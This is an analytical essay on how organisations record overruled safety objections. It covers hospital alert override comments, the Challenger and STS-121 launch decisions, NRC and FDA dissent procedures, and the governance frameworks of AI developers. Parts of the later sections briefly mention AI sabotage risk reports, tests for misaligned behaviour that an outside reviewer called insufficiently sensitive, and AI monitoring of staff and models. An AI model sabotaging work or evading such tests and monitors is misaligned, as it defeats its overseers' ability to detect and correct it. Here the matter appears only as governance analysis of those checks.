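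Even the correct reports had little effect. Staff amended only one of the faulty allergy entries while the patient was in intensive care, and the hospital did not routinely use the reason to adjust its alerts. Its previous software had handled such reports better, offering to delete the entry on the spot when a doctor overrode an alert because the patient did not have the allergy.

There is little evidence on whether redesigning the list of reasons helps. The intensive-care study cites earlier work in which customising the available reasons raised the rate of appropriate responses by about 12%. That is encouraging, but it does not show that anyone used the better answers to improve an alert. Wright and colleagues also recommend better options, but they base this on what doctors chose from existing menus, not on an experiment with new ones.

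Even a good list of override reasons probably needs a comment box. The blood pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied offered concrete next steps as override reasons, and doctors still wrote 98 comments. Some said the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, some disagreed with the recommendation, and others left the matter to another physician. The designers could not have learned this from a reason like "will review chart".

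### Giving someone the job of fixing alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee went further and recruited its own clinicians to repair alerts. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called Clickbusters. Before it began, the hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and users accepted them 1.5% of the time. Volunteers chose an alert and worked through ten steps, which included studying its logic, checking how often users accepted it, reviewing the medical evidence, and testing any change. They earned points for each stage, and more for burdensome or complicated alerts. The winners received gift cards and a trophy.

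Besides reading override comments, volunteers could examine a sample of cases in which the user had not accepted the alert, or write to the people who received it most often. The researchers advise writing to these people individually because a generic message or survey is less likely to produce helpful answers. The hospital had also added a smiling, a neutral and a sad face to its alerts. As Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020) explains, clicking on a face recorded the user's opinion and opened a box for comments, which the hospital used to direct improvements. This separates complaints about the alert from reasons for treating a particular patient differently, which a single override field tends to mix up.

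In two rounds of about three months each, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off ten and left 32 alone. Weekly alerts fell by about 71,000, or 15%, after an adjustment for changes in the alerts that nobody had touched. More than half of that reduction (40,813 a week) came from switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care, so the result depends heavily on that one change. The volunteer responsible for it was a primary care physician without the hospital's certification in building alerts. The study doesn't show whether care improved, because McCoy and colleagues didn't measure patients' health or whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

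Hospitals can find bad alerts without reading any written reasons for overriding them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The team showed the trends to a panel of more than 30 experts, who could explain most of them in one session.

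The panel could not explain the overrides of one alert, which warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. Overrides had risen sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, but a technical group found no error in the software. People who worked at the site explained in interviews that the clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19 and that many of the nurses were new. The nurses also regarded the alert as somebody else's job, with some justification, since its designers had originally intended it for infection-control administrators. The team recommended sending it silently to those administrators. The clinic had located the problem from override counts but needed interviews to find the cause, which it might have learned in April from a few honest comments.

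### Summaries by language models

Reading every comment is practical when a day's worth fits in an email, but Vanderbilt's users wrote 85,886 comments in the year to September 2023. *Why do users override alerts?* tested whether a language model could summarise them. GPT-4, which newer models have since far surpassed, summarised 3,919 comments on eight alerts, and two physicians independently summarised the same comments. Five experts rated all the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing their source.

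The experts rated the model's summaries as more complete (3.4 against 2.7) and about equally clear and accurate. They found no invented content. The model's summaries scored only slightly higher for usefulness (4.0 against 3.9), and the difference missed the researchers' own threshold for significance, although the abstract calls it significant. The model correctly understood "ambulatory" in the comments to mean that patients were walking around, while one physician had misread it as a reference to where they were. The researchers estimated that summarising a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17.

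The physicians were better than the model at identifying specific faults, which matters most for repairs. One physician noted that an alert about a blood-clotting test had checked the time of the test incorrectly, which somebody can fix. Part of one of the model's summaries read "specific medical circumstances", which is accurate but too vague to help. Summarizing by theme might also hide a single comment that identifies a serious error, although instructing the model to flag such comments could reduce that risk. The study did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts. When a model can easily summarize the comments, their volume is no longer an excuse for ignoring them, but somebody still has to act on the summaries.

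### What the successes had in common

The interventions that worked shared some features, but the studies seldom tested these features separately. Visibility to colleagues came closest to being tested, as part of the antibiotic prompt. Visibility can't be enough on its own, because prescribers at the veterans' hospitals knew that a pharmacist had to approve their orders and still gave few useful reasons. One plausible difference is that the antibiotic prompt added an embarrassing sentence to the record when a prescriber left the field blank. The success of the monthly emails suggests that clinicians care how they compare with their peers, but the emails compared prescribing rates, not reasons.

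The antibiotic alert appeared only for respiratory infections and not for patients with exempting conditions, so clinicians rarely had to justify an obviously correct order. No trial here compared rare prompts with frequent ones, so the benefit of using few prompts is an inference. The main evidence for it is that doctors enter meaningless reasons when alerts are constant.

Having a named person read the comments made an obvious difference at Partners, where complaints had accumulated for almost two years while the faults continued. Nobody tested this in an experiment, but the sequence from comment to investigation to correction is easy to follow, and for the digoxin rule it halved the number of alerts. None of these studies shows whether doctors write better comments when they know who will read them.

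Whoever reads the reasons also needs the power to change the warning. Clickbusters gave its volunteers a way to do this, and they changed or removed 52 of the 84 alerts they examined. At the Mayo Clinic, by contrast, experts attributed four of the eight most persistently overridden alerts to regulatory requirements. In such cases, even a perfect explanation from a nurse may not change the alert, which gives nurses little reason to keep explaining their overrides.

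Replying to commenters is the least tested feature. Clickbusters encouraged volunteers to contact users who had left feedback, and *Why do users override alerts?* suggests that people would write more substantial comments if they expected prompt action. Neither measured the effect of replying. A hospital could test this with little effort by replying to a random half of its commenters and comparing what the two groups write over the following year.

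## What happened when other safety-critical organisations recorded overruled dissent?

An engineer who objects may be risking her career, and she has to keep working with the people she contradicts. If they ignore her twice, she may soften her third objection or keep it to herself, whereas a hospital alert uses the same wording however many times it appears. Unlike an alert, she can also explain her evidence, answer the decision-maker's reasons or change her mind.

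Organisations where people object to their colleagues' decisions are therefore a closer match for AI companies. Outsiders can now follow several such disputes at NASA, at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors, and at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. For each dispute, we ask who wrote the objection down, who had to answer it, who saw the answer, and what later readers could learn.

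These cases are few and unrepresentative. Two are well documented only because investigators collected the papers after something went badly wrong. Overruled objections before uneventful launches have mostly left no public record. The cases can show how a record helps or misleads a reader, but not how often overruled objectors are right or whether better records prevent accidents.

### The Challenger launch

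On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the booster joints and make them seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the following hours from documents and testimony.

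The engineers set out their concerns in charts, some handwritten, and faxed the charts to NASA. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The objection was therefore on paper, in the engineers' own words, more than twelve hours before the launch.

NASA's managers on the call disputed the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they concluded that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching. NASA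 asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed it with one vice president's signature.

Nobody had to answer the engineers' objection to launching Challenger. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but on the evening before the launch felt it had to prove they would fail. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The engineers couldn't prove this because they had little data from cold conditions, and they had objected because of that lack of data.

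At about 5 a.m. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, saw the second fax, the signed recommendation to launch. He had heard that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching, but he understood that everyone now agreed. He told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed the launch. The launch director, the head of the shuttle programme and two other senior officials testified that they had heard nothing of Thiokol's objections. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had telephoned the programme head, Arnold Aldrich, late the night before about the ships that would recover the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings because he regarded the matter as settled at his own level.

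Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Officials who say after such an accident that they would have stopped the launch may be overestimating their caution. But NASA's leaders never had the chance to make that decision, so it's only loosely true that they overrode the engineers. People below them did that, then sent them a document that left out the disagreement.

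The decision also looked unanimous partly because nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked, at the end of the conference call, whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly testified that he had already had his say and accepted that managers were entitled to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. Managers told him that the launch was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

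Senior officials would not have learned of the problem from the older paperwork either. After O-ring damage on an earlier flight, NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, and Mulloy had waived it for six consecutive flights. Aldrich and his superior did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not enter the erosion in the log that tracked problems from one flight to the next. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

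A separate warning that morning failed because of its wording. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, feared that ice on the launch pad might damage it. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". The president of the Rockwell division meant this as advice not to launch, but Aldrich took it to mean that the ice added a small risk Rockwell could not quantify. The Commission criticised NASA's response but could not find a clear no-launch recommendation in Rockwell's statement. It also found that the ice did not cause the accident. A form requiring each contractor to choose "go" or "no-go" might have exposed the misunderstanding before the launch.

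### A written "no-go" for Discovery

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. In June 2006 the agency spent two days reviewing whether Discovery was ready to fly mission STS-121. The main dispute was about foam on the tank's "ice-frost ramps", which covered the metal fittings that held pipes and a cable tray. Engineers had rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected the foam to cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no shuttle had previously flown with a system formally rated an unacceptable risk.

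Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted "no-go". The readiness certificate was worded for people who agreed, so each man wrote his own position above his signature. Despite their votes, neither objected to NASA going ahead with the launch, because the foam endangered the vehicle but not the crew.

Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch and explained his reasons to reporters the same day (transcript in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing*, 2006). The ramps had not caused either of the two shuttle losses in 114 flights, so he thought "probable" was the wrong label. If foam did damage Discovery, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until another spacecraft collected them. NASA also had to finish building the station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and a delay would put more pressure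 on the last flights. Griffin openly accepted a risk to the programme and said he would not want to continue it after another major accident.

Two days later, O'Connor and Scolese repeated in a joint statement that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying (NASA, 2006). Readers can therefore compare the objection with the answer, each in its author's own words, and check parts of the answer. For example, Griffin had justified only a few flights with the existing ramps, so anyone could count how many NASA flew before changing them. He also cited his schedule, a reason that decision-makers may be tempted to leave out of a safety document.

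The handwritten notes recorded roughly the position that NASA's present rules describe as disagreeing with a decision but fully supporting it. This position confused the press, and one reporter asked for an explanation that a next-door neighbour could understand. O'Connor told Harwood that a dissent would normally lead to a second review at a higher level, but that Griffin, who would have decided the appeal, was already in the room, so he added that he did not plan to appeal. A count of appeals would therefore miss both of the "no-go" votes that were overridden at this review.

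Opposition to the launch was also wider than the two signatures showed. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres as calling the risk "unacceptable". The formal poll covered only review board members.

Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but one safe flight is little evidence about a rating based on 100 flights. Better records alone also don't explain the difference from 1986. By 2006 NASA had lost two crews, and it had a rescue shuttle in preparation. The objectors were also in far more secure positions. O'Connor and Scolese ran their own offices at headquarters, while Boisjoly worked for a contractor, whose managers the Commission concluded had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

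### Dissent procedures at the nuclear regulator

NASA's officials had to improvise on a form, but the NRC has standing procedures for its staff to disagree. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, describes two. An employee who helps to write or review a draft can file a *non-concurrence* when the draft is up for approval. A *Differing Professional Opinion* (DPO) challenges a position the agency has already adopted. A panel examines the DPO, a manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations. Both procedures require a written rationale for the decision, and the employee can ask the agency to publish the case. Employees can file a DPO anonymously, but this isn't practical for a non-concurrence because colleagues know who is reviewing the draft.

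One of these files, the NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010), concerns the agency's plan to close a long-running safety issue. It includes memos between named officials and a manager's response to the employee's appeal. A reader can follow the dispute through two levels of management, although the NRC published the file about two years after the case began.

Few employees use the procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the total for both at about ten a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004; one had been withdrawn and 24 had led to a decision. The count doesn't show how many decisions favoured the employee, so we can't tell from it whether filing a DPO tends to change anything.

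Harrison warns against judging the procedures by these numbers, because filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and nobody can count the disagreements that colleagues settle informally. His team collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and tried to check them against the NRC's tracking data. The NRC had recorded every case, and the data confirmed that cases took too long. But the data contained nothing to check the other concerns against, such as those about the independence of reviewers and the quality of reviews.

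The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) evidence about fear of retaliation comes from surveys and audits. The agency assessed its dissent procedures in 1987, 1989 and 1994 and found each time that staff feared reprisals, according to a 2000 audit by its Office of the Inspector General. A 2014 NRC post called the differing professional opinion (DPO) process sound, but reported that 15% of employees were unwilling to use it. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the regulator, cites survey results in which nearly a fifth of staff expected a DPO to harm their careers.

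Employees who had filed non-concurrences gave a worse account. In a survey reported by Government Executive (2014), 25% of them said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before it decided. Few people file non-concurrences, so these percentages must come from a small group, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the inspector general's office substantiated several claims that employees had received poor performance reviews after objecting, so fear of retaliation had some basis.

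Publishing individual cases can also make it harder to publish what happened to the objectors. In 2018 the NRC gave Lochbaum an internal study of reprisals but withheld some of the survey answers, explaining that readers might recognise employees who were publicly known to have dissented. An AI company with five objectors a year would have the same problem, even if it removed every name.

The NRC has tried to speed up both procedures, partly in response to a law and an executive order on nuclear regulation. Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days, and the target for a DPO was 135, which the agency did not always meet. According to Nuclear News, the new targets of March 2026 are 11 to 15 days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a DPO. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and a screening tool ranks issues by their importance for safety. The NRC's executive director said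 that reviews would be just as thorough. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, which shows that the agency can meet the deadlines but not whether its answers are as good as before. Even at that speed, a review would not finish in time if an AI company released a model two days after an objection.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

The NRC's best-known undocumented decision went through neither procedure. In November 2001 its staff wanted to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC (2001) set out the basis for a shutdown order in a memo dated 21 November. The plant's owner resisted, and the agency agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002.

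NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the sentence in which the staff reported this compromise. The staff judged that "sufficient information is available to justify operation of the Davis-Besse facility" until that date. The sentence does not identify the information or explain what had changed since November. Like "physician approved override" in the Riyadh hospital logs, it gives no reason a reader could test.

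The reactor closed for maintenance in February. In March inspectors found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through the six-inch steel lid, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tried to establish whether the NRC's decision to delay the shutdown had been reasonable. According to CBS News, the GAO found the decision too poorly documented to judge, but three engineering consultants it had hired concluded that the NRC's reasons "lacked credibility".

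The consultants thought the NRC had decided badly. GAO could not tell from the record whether it had, and would have had the same difficulty if the lid had been intact. If the decision was defensible, the poor record left the NRC unable to defend it. The agency had recorded its reasons for closing the reactor in far more detail than its reasons for leaving it open, although a decision to go ahead despite a warning probably needs the fuller explanation.

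Unlike the other cases, Davis-Besse had no central dissenter. The staff as a group first argued for a shutdown and then accepted the delay. A better record of that argument would still not have revealed all the danger. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) reports that inspectors saw signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass on what they knew.

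The NRC agreed that its documentation had been inadequate and, according to GAO, promised to document future decisions properly and on time, but the problem recurred. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a later DPO, in which an employee formally objected to a decision about a plant with a broken emergency diesel generator. The NRC panel that reviewed the objection found too little documentation to identify why staff had allowed 21 days for the repair.

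### Published overrides at the FDA

The FDA makes it easier to see when a senior official has departed from staff advice. According to the comparison of organisations that Harrison used, a decision-maker in the agency's drug centre who rejects a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The centre had also improved its staff survey results by making differing opinions more visible.

The fullest example concerns eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, decided to approve it against the advice of her reviewers. They objected mainly that the company, Sarepta, had not shown that the drug worked, which is not strictly a safety objection. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, lists the neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology teams among those who thought the evidence inadequate.

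Ellis Unger, a senior official who agreed with them, appealed in a 27-page submission (Unger, 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). The appeal went to a review board and then to Robert Califf, the head of the FDA. The agency later published the file, including a memo in which the acting chief scientist gave the board's view of the dispute (Borio, 2016, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*).

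Readers can see where the two sides disagreed. According to the Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, Unger argued that the drug raised dystrophin by an average of 0.3%, when patients would need levels of 10% or more to benefit. Woodcock rejected any fixed threshold and pointed out that dystrophin had clearly risen in some patients. Califf said he lacked the technical expertise to settle the question and deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority. Unger had a right to a written answer from the head of the agency, but the answer he received was mostly about who was entitled to decide.

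The appeal put on record a concern that an ordinary approval memo might have omitted, along with the response to it. Members of the board worried that Woodcock had taken an interest in whether Sarepta could afford to continue developing the drug. BioPharma Dive reports that Califf examined her conduct and found that she had stayed within her responsibilities and had not given in to outside pressure.

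As a condition of approval, the FDA also required Sarepta to run a further trial to confirm that the drug helped patients. The Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that three years later an FDA official criticised the company for failing to conduct that trial on time. Like the doctors who selected "will monitor", the agency had justified going ahead partly by what would happen next, but this commitment was public and somebody checked whether it was met. The dispute had evidently not silenced Unger, who was still in his post and objected to Sarepta's next drug on similar grounds. However, he was a senior official, and junior reviewers may have had more to lose.

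A more recent set of memos records an official being more cautious than his reviewers, rather than overruling a safety objection. In May 2025 Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, limited the approval of Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine to people aged 65 and over and people aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at high risk. FDA staff had planned to approve it for everyone aged 12 and older, according to the Marshall Independent's *FDA vaccine official restricted COVID vaccine approvals* (2025). Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KEYT that overrides usually make a product more widely available, and that he had never seen one restrict a product that reviewers considered safe and effective.

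*Center Director Decisional Memo* (Prasad, 2025) has clear strengths as a record, because Prasad takes personal responsibility for the decision and gives reasons that other scientists can dispute. He argues that severe COVID-19 had become much rarer, that studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people were prone to bias, and that even rare side effects could therefore outweigh the benefit for people at low risk. He also describes a trial that Novavax had agreed to run in people aged 50 to 64.

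The memo is much less useful as an account of the disagreement. Prasad writes, "I disagree with certain aspects of their conclusions", but does not identify those aspects or answer the reviewers' arguments. He mentions that Novavax had applied for approval for people aged 12 and over, but not that his staff had supported this. Two weeks later he restricted Moderna's new vaccine in a document titled "Center Director Override Memo", from which CBS News quotes the same sentence about disagreeing. The title makes the override easy to find, but readers have to go to the reviewers' documents to learn what he overrode.

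## What do company rules and laws require AI developers to write down?

An official in the FDA's drug centre who rejects a staff recommendation must write a memo explaining why. OpenAI and Anthropic have published no such rule for their executives. But both companies promise to write other documents, and California and the European Union now require some too, so parts of an overruled objection may be recorded in several places.

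In the invented case, an evaluator warned on Tuesday that a model's tests were too short, and the company released the model on Thursday. She might have feared that a model that fails at cyberattacks in single answers could complete one if it worked for hours. The companies' frameworks might not cover a less serious worry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only disasters that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

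### OpenAI: written advice, but no required reply

At OpenAI, the objection first has to get into a report. Staff compile a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which contains the test results and any observations that should affect how the group interprets them. If the model is likely to need safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes them, estimates the *residual risk* (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and lists notable limitations of the information. The evaluator's warning would fit in either report, but the staff who compile them decide what is notable and don't have to quote her.

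The SAG then decides what to recommend. If the model scored below the preset level in the short tests, the SAG can conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action, so her warning matters most in that case. The SAG can also ask for a "deep dive", a slower investigation that may involve outside testers. The company's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI promises to document the reports the SAG receives, its decision and its reasoning, but does not promise to record how the members were divided, so a file that reads "SAG recommended deployment" could hide the opposition of several members.

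Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, may accept or reject the advice. It can also decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The framework doesn't require leadership to record why it departed from the advice or why it didn't wait for any.

Other duties partly fill this gap. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any other decisive context, though it may summarise or redact what it publishes. If it relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them, it must publicly acknowledge the change. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The SAG's recommendations are supposed to inform that justification, so a reader would expect it to address a recommendation against release. But an executive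 could technically comply with all these rules without mentioning that the SAG had objected.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, so leadership can overrule a finding that the safeguards are inadequate only by judging the risk acceptable. The record of an override would then contain two assessments of the same risk, and a later reader would have to notice that they disagreed. It would probably contain no open statement that leadership was accepting a risk, like the one Michael Griffin made about the shuttle programme. If leadership had decided without the SAG, the record would contain only leadership's assessment.

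The justification for accepting a risk must also list the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if their capabilities have not materially changed. That exemption would not help the evaluator, because she was arguing that nobody had measured the capabilities properly, and the justification could be wrong even if the model had not changed.

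OpenAI's directors might never hear of the dispute, because the framework does not require anyone to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee that leadership has rejected the SAG's advice. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the directors may first have to know what to ask for.

The evaluator, like any OpenAI employee, can also raise concerns about violations of the *Preparedness Framework* or about how the company implements it. An objection that the tests are too short could count as a concern about implementation. In the framework, OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible violations and to correct those it substantiates, but it does not promise the employee an answer.

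Two developments in 2026 affect who writes these documents and when. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe, and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. A safety case would give the evaluator specific claims to contest. OpenAI also reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, though the company disputes this. The SAG's duties don't depend on that team, but someone with the right expertise still has to write the reports the SAG reads. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but leaves deployment governance to an appendix of the older framework.

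### Anthropic: objections that travel with the report

Anthropic's central document is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and then ask for comprehensive internal feedback, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The evaluator would object at this stage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who carries out the policy, receive the draft and the feedback. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or deploying the models. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and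 to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

The evaluator's objection therefore has a better chance of reaching the board than it would at OpenAI. Thiokol's managers sent NASA a recommendation that left out the engineers' disagreement, whereas Anthropic's executives would break their own policy if they passed on the report without the feedback. But the policy doesn't specify whether the feedback must be in the objectors' own words or include their names. The executives also don't have to answer the feedback, so the directors could receive forty comments and a decision with no explanation of how the comments affected it.

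Some feedback changes the report itself. An internal Stress-Testing Team and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a pilot report that Anthropic (2025) wrote about its models that summer. The company then edited the draft, mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly rather than to add safeguards. Edits like these are a good outcome, but a reader of the final version can't tell which sentences changed because a reviewer objected.

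Timing is a bigger problem for the evaluator, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release. If the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it has to publish an analysis of that model. The policy does not extend the rules on internal feedback to these separate analyses. The evaluator could write directly to the RSO, who approves relevant deployment decisions, but then the record would depend on what the two of them kept.

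When Anthropic starts using a sufficiently risky new model internally between two Risk Reports, it has to discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This is close to the follow-up that was missing when doctors selected "will monitor". However, the requirement applies only to internal use, and the company assesses its own decision.

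Another rule requires each report to describe noteworthy departures from the safety measures in the previous one, which can bring out awkward facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access during that time. Anthropic had disclosed smaller lapses before, reporting in 2024 that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It also extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

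### Public disagreement from outsiders

Anthropic's public report must cover the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk, whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk, and any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". It does not have to mention internal disagreement. A serious dispute among staff might qualify as material, but Anthropic decides what does. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the Claude model's own review of the misalignment assessment, which the policy does not require either.

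Outside reviewers have more freedom to disagree in public. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewers must state whether they dispute any of the report's key claims and explain why. They can also publish criticism of the company's conduct during the review, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. In its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several weak points in the reasoning and disagreed most with Anthropic about how sensitive the tests for misaligned behaviour were. That objection resembles the evaluator's, but readers can see it because METR is outside the company.

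A later review shows how to preserve an objection that has led to changes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then updated its review in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions. It published both versions and described the differences in an appendix. It recommended the original to readers because that version assessed the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the update, the criticisms that Anthropic accepted might have disappeared.

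External review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that the company had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The policy defines the trigger by model, so the filing may not make a review compulsory, though the Trust can still ask for one.

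Staff are the other check on the public Risk Report, since they can object if it omits something important. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and other regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the complete report.

### Reports of broken rules at Anthropic

Anthropic has a more formal procedure for employees who think the company has broken the policy. They can report this anonymously or under their own names, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO, one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation, and document the report and the findings.

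Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including those the company could not substantiate, so the directors could work out what share the company upheld. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the board must hear of it promptly, and Anthropic may also tell the public.

The evaluator could use this channel only if she could name a rule that the company had broken. For example, she could use it if Anthropic had written in a Risk Report that it tested models in long sessions and then stopped without tracking the change. If Anthropic had never promised such tests, her objection would be a disagreement and would belong with the internal feedback. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that this procedure is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it had not published.

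About once a year, Anthropic commissions outsiders to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These reviewers don't assess the quality of the decisions, so they could confirm that the board had received the evaluator's feedback without asking whether anyone had dealt with it.

Anthropic may eventually have much richer evidence. Its plans for the threshold on automated research include a central log of all critical AI development activities, which AI systems would search for security threats and concerning behaviour by employees or models. The log might show who opened the evaluator's message and when. The AI systems would also monitor the evaluator, which may affect what she is willing to write.

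### The other large developers

The frameworks that four other companies published in 2025 are less specific about objections. Google DeepMind allows deployment of a model with a critical capability only after the appropriate governance body finds the safety case adequate. At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Microsoft's staff send executives or their delegates documentation of the model's capabilities and a recommendation that makes the case for deployment, but the framework does not call for a case against it. Microsoft lets employees raise concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. xAI's framework mentions protection for employees who raise concerns with government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. None of the four frameworks requires the decision-maker to answer an objection in writing.

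### European, Californian and New York law

GovAI describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. That may be why these laws mostly require the same kind of document, in which a company explains how it manages risk and why it went ahead.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The report has to justify accepting the risks and state when the justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's similar commitment comes from this requirement. The report also has to describe how the company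 decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision, but it doesn't have to describe the views of the company's own staff.

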